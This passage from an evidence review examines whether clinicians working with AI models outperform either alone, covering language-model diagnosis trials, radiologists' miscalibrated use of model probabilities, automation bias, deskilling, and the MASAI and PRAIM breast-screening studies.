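The result in all six settings is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the settings come from only two studies and some clinicians judged the same case more than once. The result also depends on the measure. The X-ray readings come from Collab-CXR, and when Sun and colleagues scored readings from it as right or wrong, readers who saw the model's output did slightly better than the model. They pooled the readings differently, so the two analyses are not strictly comparable, but a team can match a model on yes-or-no answers and still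 state worse probabilities. That matters if other doctors will act on the probability, but much less if the only decision is whether to recall the patient.

### How a hospital could check its own team

A hospital that has adopted assistance normally sees only the team's results. To learn how the clinician or the model would have done alone, it must have some cases judged again, and it can't afford to do this for all of them. Khosravi and Huo propose a way to choose which ones. The hospital first runs a small pilot in which the team, a clinician alone and the model alone all judge every case. It uses the pilot to estimate which solo results it could have predicted from what it already knew about the case, and whether the team is closer to a tie with the clinician or with the model. It then randomly selects later cases for solo judgment, giving each case one probability of going to a clinician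 and another of going to the model. The probability is higher where the solo result is hard to predict and where the comparison with the team is hard to settle, and lower where the judgment is expensive. Within one comparison, the probability is proportional to the square root of the ratio of unpredictability to cost, so a scan that costs four times as much to read again has half the chance of selection, unless a preset limit applies. The hospital predicts solo results for every case, then corrects its estimate using the prediction errors in the selected cases. A case that had a one-in-five chance of selection counts five times in that correction, which makes the estimate right on average even if the predictions are poor.

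The hospital concludes that the team beats both alternatives only if the lower confidence bound on the team's advantage is above zero in both comparisons. In simulations where one comparison was much harder to settle than the other, the new method detected a superior team in 77% of runs, compared with 65% for a standard method that ignores how close each comparison is to a tie. Both methods had the same cost. When the comparisons were about equally hard, the new method detected a superior team in 39% of runs and the standard method in 44%.

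When clinicians see the model's answers, the hospital usually has those answers on file for every case, so it only needs to pay for readings by clinicians working without the model. These clinicians must not have already seen the model's answer to the case they are reading. The hospital also needs a reference standard, which no sampling method can provide.

### Trials with language models

Language models can suggest diagnoses or treatments from a written account of a patient. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early randomised trial of this kind of help. In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT as well as their usual resources, such as reference websites, and half had only those resources. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses,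 the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which group the answer came from.

Clinicians had a median score of 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

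The 92% comes from just three runs of the model on the six cases. Goh and colleagues had also refined their prompt before the test, while the physicians had to write their own. Some of the model's lead when working alone may therefore reflect the researchers' prompt. The researchers suggest training physicians in prompting or building prepared prompts into the software.

A companion trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, covered management decisions about what to test, how to treat and how to handle risk. The researchers randomly assigned 92 physicians to work on five cases with or without GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, those without it 35.7% and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. GPT-4 therefore improved physicians' scores, but there was no evidence that physicians using it did better than GPT-4 alone. The confidence interval for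 the difference between assisted physicians and GPT-4 alone ran from −9.0 to +7.2 percentage points, so either could have been clearly better.

Assisted physicians spent about two minutes longer on each case and wrote more. Longer answers tended to score higher, partly because graders did not subtract points for wrong statements. Adjusting for answer length reduced the physicians' gain from 6.5 to 3.7 points. A separate check found severe potential harm in 7.7% of assisted answers and 7.5% of unassisted ones.

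Both trials used a model now several generations old. Stronger models have since raised the scores of assisted physicians in some trials, but a better model also raises the score the team has to beat. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, on difficult cases that combined text with other material. One group answered unaided. The other answered, saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. The unaided group was right 37.2% of the time, the assisted group 57.5% and GPT-5 alone 77.1%.

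Incorrect suggestions barely reduced the doctors' accuracy. Of 69 correct first answers, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. The shortfall came from not taking good advice. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctor adopted the correct diagnosis in 85 of these and did not in the other 93.

Bentegeac and colleagues also summarise a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested two ways for physicians to work with a model. One raised physicians' accuracy from 75% to 82%, and the other raised it to 85%, but the model alone reached 90%.

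Physicians who used Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for sale in Europe for medical use, were no more accurate than the model alone or physicians without it. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* reported these results from the ALLIANCE trial in September 2026. The researchers gave three cases from published reports to 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists. Physicians who used the software put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for those who used their own resources and 33.3% for the software alone. Physicians took 94 seconds per case with the software and 206 seconds without it.

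The same accuracy in half the time could be useful to a busy clinic. But the assisted physicians' average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, well above their accuracy, and the researchers saw signs that many relied on the software too much. The trial included only three cases, so it can't show how well the software would work across rheumatology.

The main counterexample is a trial with 68 medical students. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025) found that students with a language model did better than both unassisted students and the model alone. The assisted students put the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the unassisted students. In one case, 85.3% of the assisted students and none of the others were right.

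This trial and ALLIANCE had very different results, although several of the same researchers worked on both. The trials used different models and participants, which prevents a clean comparison. The time people took also differed. Students with the model spent 505 seconds per case, longer than students without it (287 seconds) and over five times as long as the physicians with Prof. Valmed. The students may have questioned the model and weighed its replies, while many of the physicians may have accepted the software's proposals without doing so. To test this, researchers would need to vary the time available while keeping the model and the cases the same.

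The table puts these trials together. The first two rows show scores on a marking scheme and the others show the share of correct diagnoses:

| Trial | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, two ways of working together | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Kidney disease, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
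| Rheumatology, physicians, certified software | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Rheumatology, students | 32.4% | 77.5% | lower than with students |

### Why before-and-after gains mislead

In some studies, researchers ask each doctor for an answer, show the model's advice and count how many answers improve. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li and colleagues (2026) had 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnose 40 cases twice, the second time with suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. But both rounds took place on the same day, and Li and colleagues warn that the physicians may have remembered the cases. The study also had no comparison group that diagnosed the cases a second time without the model.

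ALLIANCE shows how much a second look can contribute. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the physicians' scores before they consulted anything. Accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% among physicians who used Prof. Valmed, but it rose about as much, from 23.3% to 35.0%, among those who used ordinary search tools.

The kidney trial has a related problem. Before they saw GPT-5's suggestions, doctors in the assisted group were right only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% in the unaided group. This could be chance, or doctors may put less effort into a first answer when they know that help is coming. The assisted doctors improved by 32 points after seeing the suggestions but ended up 20 points ahead of the unaided group, and the 20-point difference is the fairer estimate of the benefit. Even that may be too high, because the unaided group had no other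 resources to consult, whereas doctors in ordinary practice look things up when they are stuck.

Training may also affect the size of the gain. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, physicians who had taken a course on using AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without the model. Bentegeac and colleagues, who cite the trial, take this as a sign that assistance works better when users are prepared for it.

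The form of the advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), a radiology experiment, physicians who saw a model's standard output were 5.0 points more accurate than those who saw no advice, and physicians who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Both differences could be due to chance. A trial that tests only one format can therefore underestimate how helpful a model would be in another.

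### Do written cases favour the model?

Every language-model trial in the table used written cases, which gives doctors a strong objection to the results. Someone had already interviewed and examined the patient, chosen the tests and left out the irrelevant details, leaving a short text containing the facts that point to the diagnosis. Language models are best at turning such a text into a diagnosis, and the trials didn't test the rest of a doctor's work. Goh and colleagues make this point about their own trial and warn against using its results to justify diagnosis without a physician.

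Written cases also remove one of the main sources of synergy, the doctor's private evidence, because she and the model read the same page. She can't notice that the patient is more breathless than the notes suggest or that he hesitates when asked about alcohol. Such facts, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, reach her only if the case writer includes them, and then the model has them too. A trial with written cases can still show synergy if the doctor interprets the shared facts differently from the model, but it can't measure what she would have contributed by seeing the patient.

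The objection that the cases were artificial is weaker as a defence of how doctors used the advice. In the kidney trial, doctors were given the same facts as GPT-5, along with the correct diagnosis, and still missed it in 93 of 178 answers. Artificial cases can explain why the model did so well alone, but not why doctors failed to accept its correct answers. Doctors may apply habits to written cases that work better with real patients, where a suggestion from someone who has not seen the patient deserves some suspicion.

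The objection doesn't apply to the image studies either, because a chest X-ray is the same evidence that a radiologist uses at work, and no writer has picked out the relevant parts. Assisted clinicians still did worse than the model in Khosravi and Huo's analysis. Their X-ray settings also allow a small test of private evidence, because some readers had the patient's history while the model had only the image. When readers had the history, the model's lead over assisted readers was 1.4 points instead of 1.8 in one design and 1.6 instead of 2.5 in the other. The objection predicts a smaller lead, but these differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

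Studies closer to practice give the objection more support. Bentegeac and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' 2026 review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, in which the models outperformed the human comparators in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons. They did so less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians were more experienced. The review found only 19 randomised trials among the studies that used real-world data. The study of bleeding patients described earlier also supports the objection, because emergency doctors knew something relevant that a nine-item score did not include.

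These findings compare clinicians with models and don't test teams. They are still relevant to whether a team can beat both, because in Vaccaro and colleagues' review, combining people and models improved performance when people were the stronger member and reduced it when the model was. If a model's lead shrinks or disappears with real patients, a team has a better chance of beating the model than the written cases suggest. The management trial loosely fits this pattern, since physicians received the facts of each case in stages and those with assistance scored almost the same as the model. But its tasks and scoring also differed from the diagnosis trial's.

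A fair test with real patients would also need a definition of "the model alone." A model that reads X-rays can work from the image file, but a language model needs someone to supply the history and examination findings. If a doctor collects them, her choice of questions shapes the model's answer. If the model questions the patient directly, its score must reflect any facts it fails to obtain.

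## Why do clinicians reject correct advice and accept wrong advice?

Doctors in the kidney trial often rejected GPT-5's correct diagnoses, while clinicians in other experiments have accepted wrong advice from a model. The same clinician can make both mistakes, because both can come from giving the model's evidence too much or too little weight relative to her own.

### How radiologists use a model's probability

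In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each possible finding and recommended whether to follow it up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw a model's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's history, which the model did not have. The reference standard was the average opinion of five chest specialists. The readings make up Collab-CXR, the public dataset used in several of the earlier analyses.

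Some of the radiologists read the same patients' X-rays with and without the model, in sessions at least two weeks apart. Others read each case first without the model and then with it. The researchers could therefore see how the model's output changed a radiologist's opinion of a given X-ray.

The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. On these, the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its output moved the probabilities they gave 18% closer to the model's, on average, but no closer to the reference standard. The output made the radiologists more accurate when the model's probability for a finding was close to zero, and less accurate when it was intermediate. Someone who correctly combines new evidence with what she already knows should not become less accurate, on average, for any range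 of outputs, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence wrongly.

To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation:

log(odds with the model) = b × (model's evidence) + d × log(odds without the model)

The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). The model's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its output changes the odds. Under Bayes' rule, b and d are both 1, and the factor includes only what the model adds to what the radiologist already knows. Fitting the equation to the radiologists' answers gave b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they weighted the model's evidence at about a quarter of what Bayes' rule requires. The equation fitted much better under the assumption that the radiologists treated the model's output as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

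### A worked update

Suppose 20% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 50%. The model has analysed the same shadow and gives 40%. Assume for simplicity that the model has already taken account of everything she noticed, so 40% is the right answer and she should lower her estimate.

If she treats the output as independent evidence, she will instead raise her estimate, because 40% is higher than the usual 20%. In odds, 20% is 1 to 4 and 40% is 2 to 3, or 2.67 times as high. Multiplying her own even odds by 2.67 gives a probability of 73%. This counts the shadow twice, because her estimate and the model's are both based partly on it.

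With a weight of 0.26, the factor is 2.67 to the power of 0.26, or 1.29, and she ends at 56%. Her weight on her own opinion makes no difference here, because the logarithm of even odds is zero. The table adds a second case, in which the model gives 5%:

| Model's output | Right answer | Double counting, full weight | Double counting, weight of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 73% | 56% |
| 5% | 5% | 17% | 40% |

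When the model gives 40%, double counting moves her estimate in the wrong direction, and under-weighting the model limits the error. When it gives 5%, she moves her estimate in the right direction but not nearly far enough. Advising her to trust the model more would improve her estimate in the 5% case and worsen it in the 40% case.

In 22.5% of the experiment's assessments, treating the AI output as independent evidence would have moved radiologists away from the reference standard, and seeing the output moved them 4.2 percentage points further from it. In 25.1%, treating it that way would have moved them closer without overshooting, and they moved 9.5 points closer. In the remaining 52.4%, it would have moved them in the right direction but could have overshot, and they moved 3.2 points further away. These gains and losses almost cancel out, so the average effect was close to zero.

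Radiologists lowered their probabilities when the model was confident that a finding was absent. This does not fit an explanation that Agarwal and colleagues considered, that fear of being sued might make radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower it. Distrust is not an obvious explanation either, since only 16% of participants thought the model inaccurate. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The study's estimates assume that a radiologist's unaided probabilities capture everything her reading and the model's have in common, which is hard to check.

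Unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues conclude, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the model alone.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, is easiest to measure when researchers plant the errors themselves. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that readers graded correctly:

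| Readers | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced readers were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But these figures compare wrong advice with correct advice, not with no advice, so the gaps include both the harm of wrong suggestions and the benefit of correct ones.

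Trials with language models have since used a similar method. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers had inserted serious mistakes into one group's suggestions, while the other group's were free of errors.

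The newsletter AI-Rx reports that three of the six cases contained mistakes and that average scores were 84.9% with error-free suggestions and 73.3% with flawed ones. If the mistakes lowered scores only in those three cases, the gap there was about 23 points. This trial also lacked a group without advice, so it can't show whether flawed suggestions were worse than no advice.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 healthcare professionals. It reports that correct advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the level without advice. The review adds that people are more likely to accept an output when it is hard to check. A physician can quickly verify a drug dose but may have no independent way to check a ranking of ten rare diseases.

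Automation bias varies in strength. In the kidney trial, incorrect suggestions did almost no harm. Those doctors had committed to an answer before they saw GPT-5's, whereas the mammography readers could see the suggestion while they graded. Most of the doctors in the kidney trial were also specialists working on cases in their own field. The trials differ in too many ways to separate these possible explanations.

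### Does experience predict who benefits?

A hospital might expect experienced clinicians to gain more from a model if they are better at resisting wrong advice. Yu, Moehring and colleagues tested for this pattern among 140 of the Collab-CXR radiologists in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024). They measured how far each radiologist's assessments were from the reference standard, on average, with and without the model, on a scale from 0 to 100.

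In the half of the radiologists who benefited most, the average error fell by 0.47 points, while in the other half it rose by 0.36. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit. When the researchers used all three to divide the radiologists into a group likely to gain more and a group likely to gain less, the two groups gained almost exactly the same amount.

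The mammography experiment measured resistance to wrong advice, while Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of a model that was usually right. The findings are compatible because an experienced radiologist may be misled less by the model's errors and also helped less by its correct answers.

Weaker radiologists did not reliably benefit more either. Yu and colleagues tested this by measuring skill on one set of patients and improvement on another. When they used the same patients for both, regression to the mean produced a strong but false relationship between lower skill and greater improvement. For example, suppose a radiologist who is normally right 90% of the time has bad luck with her unaided cases and scores 84%. If she then returns to 90% with a model that had no effect on her, she will look like a weak reader whom the model helped by six points.

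The accuracy of the model's output mattered more. When the model's probability was within 20 points of the reference standard, the radiologists' error fell by 0.68 points. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, their error rose by 16.8 points. The radiologists could not reliably tell good outputs from bad ones, even when the model was badly wrong.

Radiologists may benefit more from knowing how accurate they are than from experience. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) compared the average confidence of all 227 radiologists with their accuracy. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time but 98% confident on average has a gap of eight points. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose gap was one standard deviation smaller gained 0.49 percentage points more from the model, a difference almost as large as the average gain of 0.52 points. Among radiologists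 with similar gaps, the less accurate ones gained more.

This result is plausible, because a radiologist who knows when she is unsure also knows when to rely on the model. But the relationship was not statistically significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists based on Yu and colleagues' study, or when the match between confidence and accuracy was measured in two other ways. A hospital would learn more by testing its own radiologists with and without the model.

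### When readers know that the first opinion came from AI

Clinicians may also judge an opinion by its source. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial model served as first readers, each drawing boxes around suspicious areas. Four other radiologists, the second readers, then reviewed every woman's images and could accept, dismiss or add boxes. For each second reader, the researchers randomly chose which cases came with the model's boxes and which with a radiologist's. They also randomly chose whether to reveal the source.

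Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they knew who had made the first reading, and in 13.6% when they didn't know. These figures combine first readings by radiologists and by the model, so they don't show that the label "AI" itself made second readers more careful. But they corrected the model's errors more readily than a radiologist's. Among first opinions that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the opinion came from the model.

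Even so, final decisions were less accurate when the model went first. The figures count each breast separately:

| First reader | First opinion correct | Final decision correct | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 84.5% | 85.0% | 90.7% | 83.6% |
| Model | 74.0% | 80.8% | 85.2% | 79.5% |

Second readers fixed more of the model's errors than of radiologists' errors, but the model made many more to begin with. For every 1,000 breasts, the model's first opinion was wrong for about 260, and the final decision was wrong for about 192. When a radiologist gave the first opinion, it was wrong for about 155, and the final decision was wrong for about 150. Starting with the model therefore left about 42 more errors. These numbers are approximate because the study's count of first and second opinions implies more first-reader errors than the accuracies in the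 table do.

Most of the model's extra errors were false alarms. The researchers had set its threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, and at that threshold its specificity was 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. A better model or a different threshold could change the result.

The model's errors may also have been easier to spot. Second readers dismissed 63% of its false alarms about large harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about harmless masses. The statistical analysis accounted for whether the first opinion was right, but not for how obvious an error was. The readers' apparent scepticism towards AI may therefore be partly a reaction to obvious mistakes.

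Second readers also dismissed 13 correctly flagged cancers, all flagged by the model. They knew the flag came from the model in seven of these readings but not in the other six, so prejudice against AI does not seem to explain the dismissals. Many of these cancers were small or faint, and frequent false alarms may have made the readers less attentive to the model's flags.

### Explanations, confidence displays and training

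For a team to outperform the model, a remedy has to help clinicians tell correct advice from wrong advice. As explained earlier, raising or lowering their trust in all advice would not be enough.

Explanations might do this by letting a clinician check the model's reasoning. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The studies that Berger and colleagues re-examined, described earlier, suggest that explanations may work better when people also learn which answers were right.

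In experiments that Nalisnick and colleagues review, showing people the model's confidence did not work best when the stated probabilities were accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people tended to do better when the displayed confidence was deliberately skewed. Cao and colleagues found that confidence scores helped, but that calibrating them made no difference.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez explain that clinicians reject correct advice and accept wrong advice because they have information of their own. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 70% probability of disease, and 70 of them have it. The clinician strongly suspects disease in 50 of these patients, and 45 of them have it. She is unsure about the other 50, and 25 of them have it. The model is calibrated overall, but the right probability is 90% for the patients she suspects and 50% for the rest. The model's probabilities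 would be more useful if they were calibrated separately for each level of her confidence.

Such a display could also correct the double counting in the X-ray experiment. If a radiologist entered 50%, the system could show her that 40% of past patients had the finding when she estimated 50% and the model estimated 40%. She would no longer have to guess how far the two readings overlapped. The hospital would need enough past cases for each pair of estimates, and she would have to enter hers before seeing the model's.

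*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of a simpler display. Seventy-two physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with a language model's recommendations, half of which contained deliberate errors. According to the trial registration, which Syfrah reproduces, one group first saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests and then saw a colour-coded confidence signal beside each recommendation. Including correct recommendations is a strength of the design because it lets researchers check whether physicians become more selective or just more suspicious of all advice.

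Training has not removed either kind of error. The Pakistani physicians did worse with flawed suggestions despite their 20-hour course. Before starting, the Collab-CXR radiologists learned how the model worked and how accurate it was. They also saw 50 example X-rays with its output and had to pass a comprehension test. About 60% had used AI tools before, yet the radiologists still gave the model too little weight and counted shared evidence twice. Neither experiment had an untrained comparison group, though, so training may have reduced the errors.

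General courses may also teach the wrong thing. A radiologist who knows that the model is better than most of her colleagues still doesn't know how to respond when it estimates a probability of 40% and she estimates 50%. Feedback on the cases where she and the model disagreed could teach her how to respond.

Radiologists in ordinary practice change how they respond to a model over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in an American health system as they used a model that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the model's flags in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned from later results that the model was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Agreement rates can't distinguish these explanations, because they don't show which of the rejected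 flags were real clots.

The radiologists seem to have rejected alerts for different reasons. Those who moved the cursor over about a quarter of the model's alerts agreed with it 91% of the time when it flagged a clot. Agreement was 81% among both those who rarely did this and those who did it most often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who rarely looked were bypassing the alerts, while those who looked most often were examining them critically. Training in how to assess alerts would do little for radiologists who never open them.

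### Loss of skill

A clinician who relies on a model for long enough may become worse at doing the task without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes polyps, growths that could become cancerous. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* cites an analysis of 43 trials that found doctors detect more polyps with AI assistance. The concern is that doctors who get used to this assistance may detect fewer polyps without it than they did before.

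*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared the colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those they performed without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

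This was an observational study with no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed to the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each examination. The patients examined without AI may also have differed between the two periods. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures, although doctors could become less attentive much sooner if they expect the system to point things out.

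Lost skill would also weaken the team while the model is running. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the team got 918 right, against the model's 900, because it kept 40 correct answers that only the clinician had given. If fading skill reduced those 40 to 20 and nothing else changed, the team would get 898 right, fewer than the model alone. The random checks of unaided clinicians described earlier could reveal this decline if the hospital compared the results over time with those of colleagues who have not yet started using the model.

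## What happened when breast screening programmes let a model share the reading?

Two studies, one in Sweden and one in Germany, let a model share the reading in routine breast screening. Together they covered more than half a million women. In both, radiologists with the model found more cancers than radiologists without it, and recall rates changed little. Neither study had a group in which the model decided alone, so they can show that radiologists do better with the model than without it and that it saves work, but not that the combination beats either alone.

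### MASAI: one radiologist for most women

The MASAI trial ran at four Swedish sites from April 2021 to December 2022. Software randomly assigned each completed mammogram either to the usual two radiologists or to reading with a model called Transpara. The model scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

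For scores of 8 and above, the model also marked suspicious areas on the images. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only at the end of their own reading. The model never cleared or recalled anyone itself, but radiologists were told to recall women with scores in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The final results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, and the counts of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*:

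| | With the model | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With the model, radiologists made 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers. This was a 29% increase in detection (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), which is unlikely to be due to chance. Needless recalls hardly changed, at 772 with the model and 765 without it.

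The trial tested the score, the marks, the number of readers and the instruction about the top 1% as one package, so it can't show which part found the extra cancers. Removing a second reader would not normally increase detection, so the gain probably came from one or more of the other three. The researchers also caution that they used one type of mammography machine, one model and mostly experienced radiologists, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*.

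### What the 12% difference in interval cancers establishes

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with the model. But the researchers designed the trial to test for non-inferiority, because the main worry about removing a second reader is that women will be worse off. They decided in advance to accept the new method if the results ruled out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more. At the Swedish rate, a 20% increase would mean one more interval cancer for about every 2,800 women. Whether the saved work would justify that increase is a value judgement.

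The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method passed because the upper end was below the limit of 1.20. That range corresponds to between about 0.6 fewer and about 0.3 more interval cancers per 1,000 women. The trial therefore gives good evidence that cutting the reading by 44% in this way did not cause a large rise in interval cancers. It doesn't establish that the model reduced them, because chance would produce a difference at least this big about 41% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

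A larger trial could settle the matter, but because interval cancers are so rare, it would need roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

Lund University announced the result under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the counts but suggests more than the trial can support. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant. There were also fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes with the model (43) than without it (59), but Gommers and colleagues present those figures as descriptive only.

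### PRAIM: a "normal" tag and a safety net

The German study, PRAIM, was much larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) presents data on 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. The model came from Vara, the company whose decision-referral system Leibig and colleagues had tested on old records. Vara funded PRAIM and helped to design it and write the report.

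Two radiologists read every examination, and either or both could use software that showed the model's output. The model tagged 57% of examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It classed another 1.5% as highly suspicious, but the software hid this at first. If the radiologist judged one of those examinations normal, an alert that Eisemann and colleagues call a safety net outlined the suspicious area, and she had to reconsider.

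Among the 260,739 women in the model group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to a real cancer, because the study has not reported interval cancers.

The tag may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. In the model group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal. In the control group, where they did not see the tag, they found 25 among 107,164. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 16 more in the model group. Automation bias may have made them look less carefully at examinations tagged normal, but the numbers are small and the groups differed in other ways. Even if the tag caused 16 misses, the alerts led to far more diagnoses than that.

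### How choosing when to use the model could bias the result

In PRAIM, after adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the model and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjustment was necessary because radiologists could decide for each examination whether to use the model's software, and could see the "normal" tag before deciding.

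Some radiologists read all the examinations tagged normal in the new software, then switched to their old software for the rest, so healthy women were more likely to end up in the model group. They switched because the new software at first could not enlarge all four images together, and annotations made in it did not display properly in other software when colleagues met to discuss a case.

An invented example shows how this misleads. Suppose the model makes no difference at all, and that 10,000 examinations include 60 cancers, none of them tagged normal:

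| | Read with the model | Read without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 4,000 examinations, no cancers | 2,000 examinations, no cancers |
| Not tagged | 2,000 examinations, 30 cancers | 2,000 examinations, 30 cancers |
| Cancers per 1,000 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The model looks harmful only because radiologists used it for more of the healthy women.

To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated each examination's propensity score, the probability that its radiologists would use the model given its tag. They then applied overlap weighting, which weights each examination read with the model by its probability of being read without it, and each one read without the model by its probability of being read with it. In the example, radiologists used the model for two thirds of the tagged examinations, so those read with it get a weight of one third and those read without it get two thirds.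 Both groups then contain the equivalent of 1,333 tagged examinations and 1,000 untagged ones, and their cancer rates are equal.

In the real data, the adjustment made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

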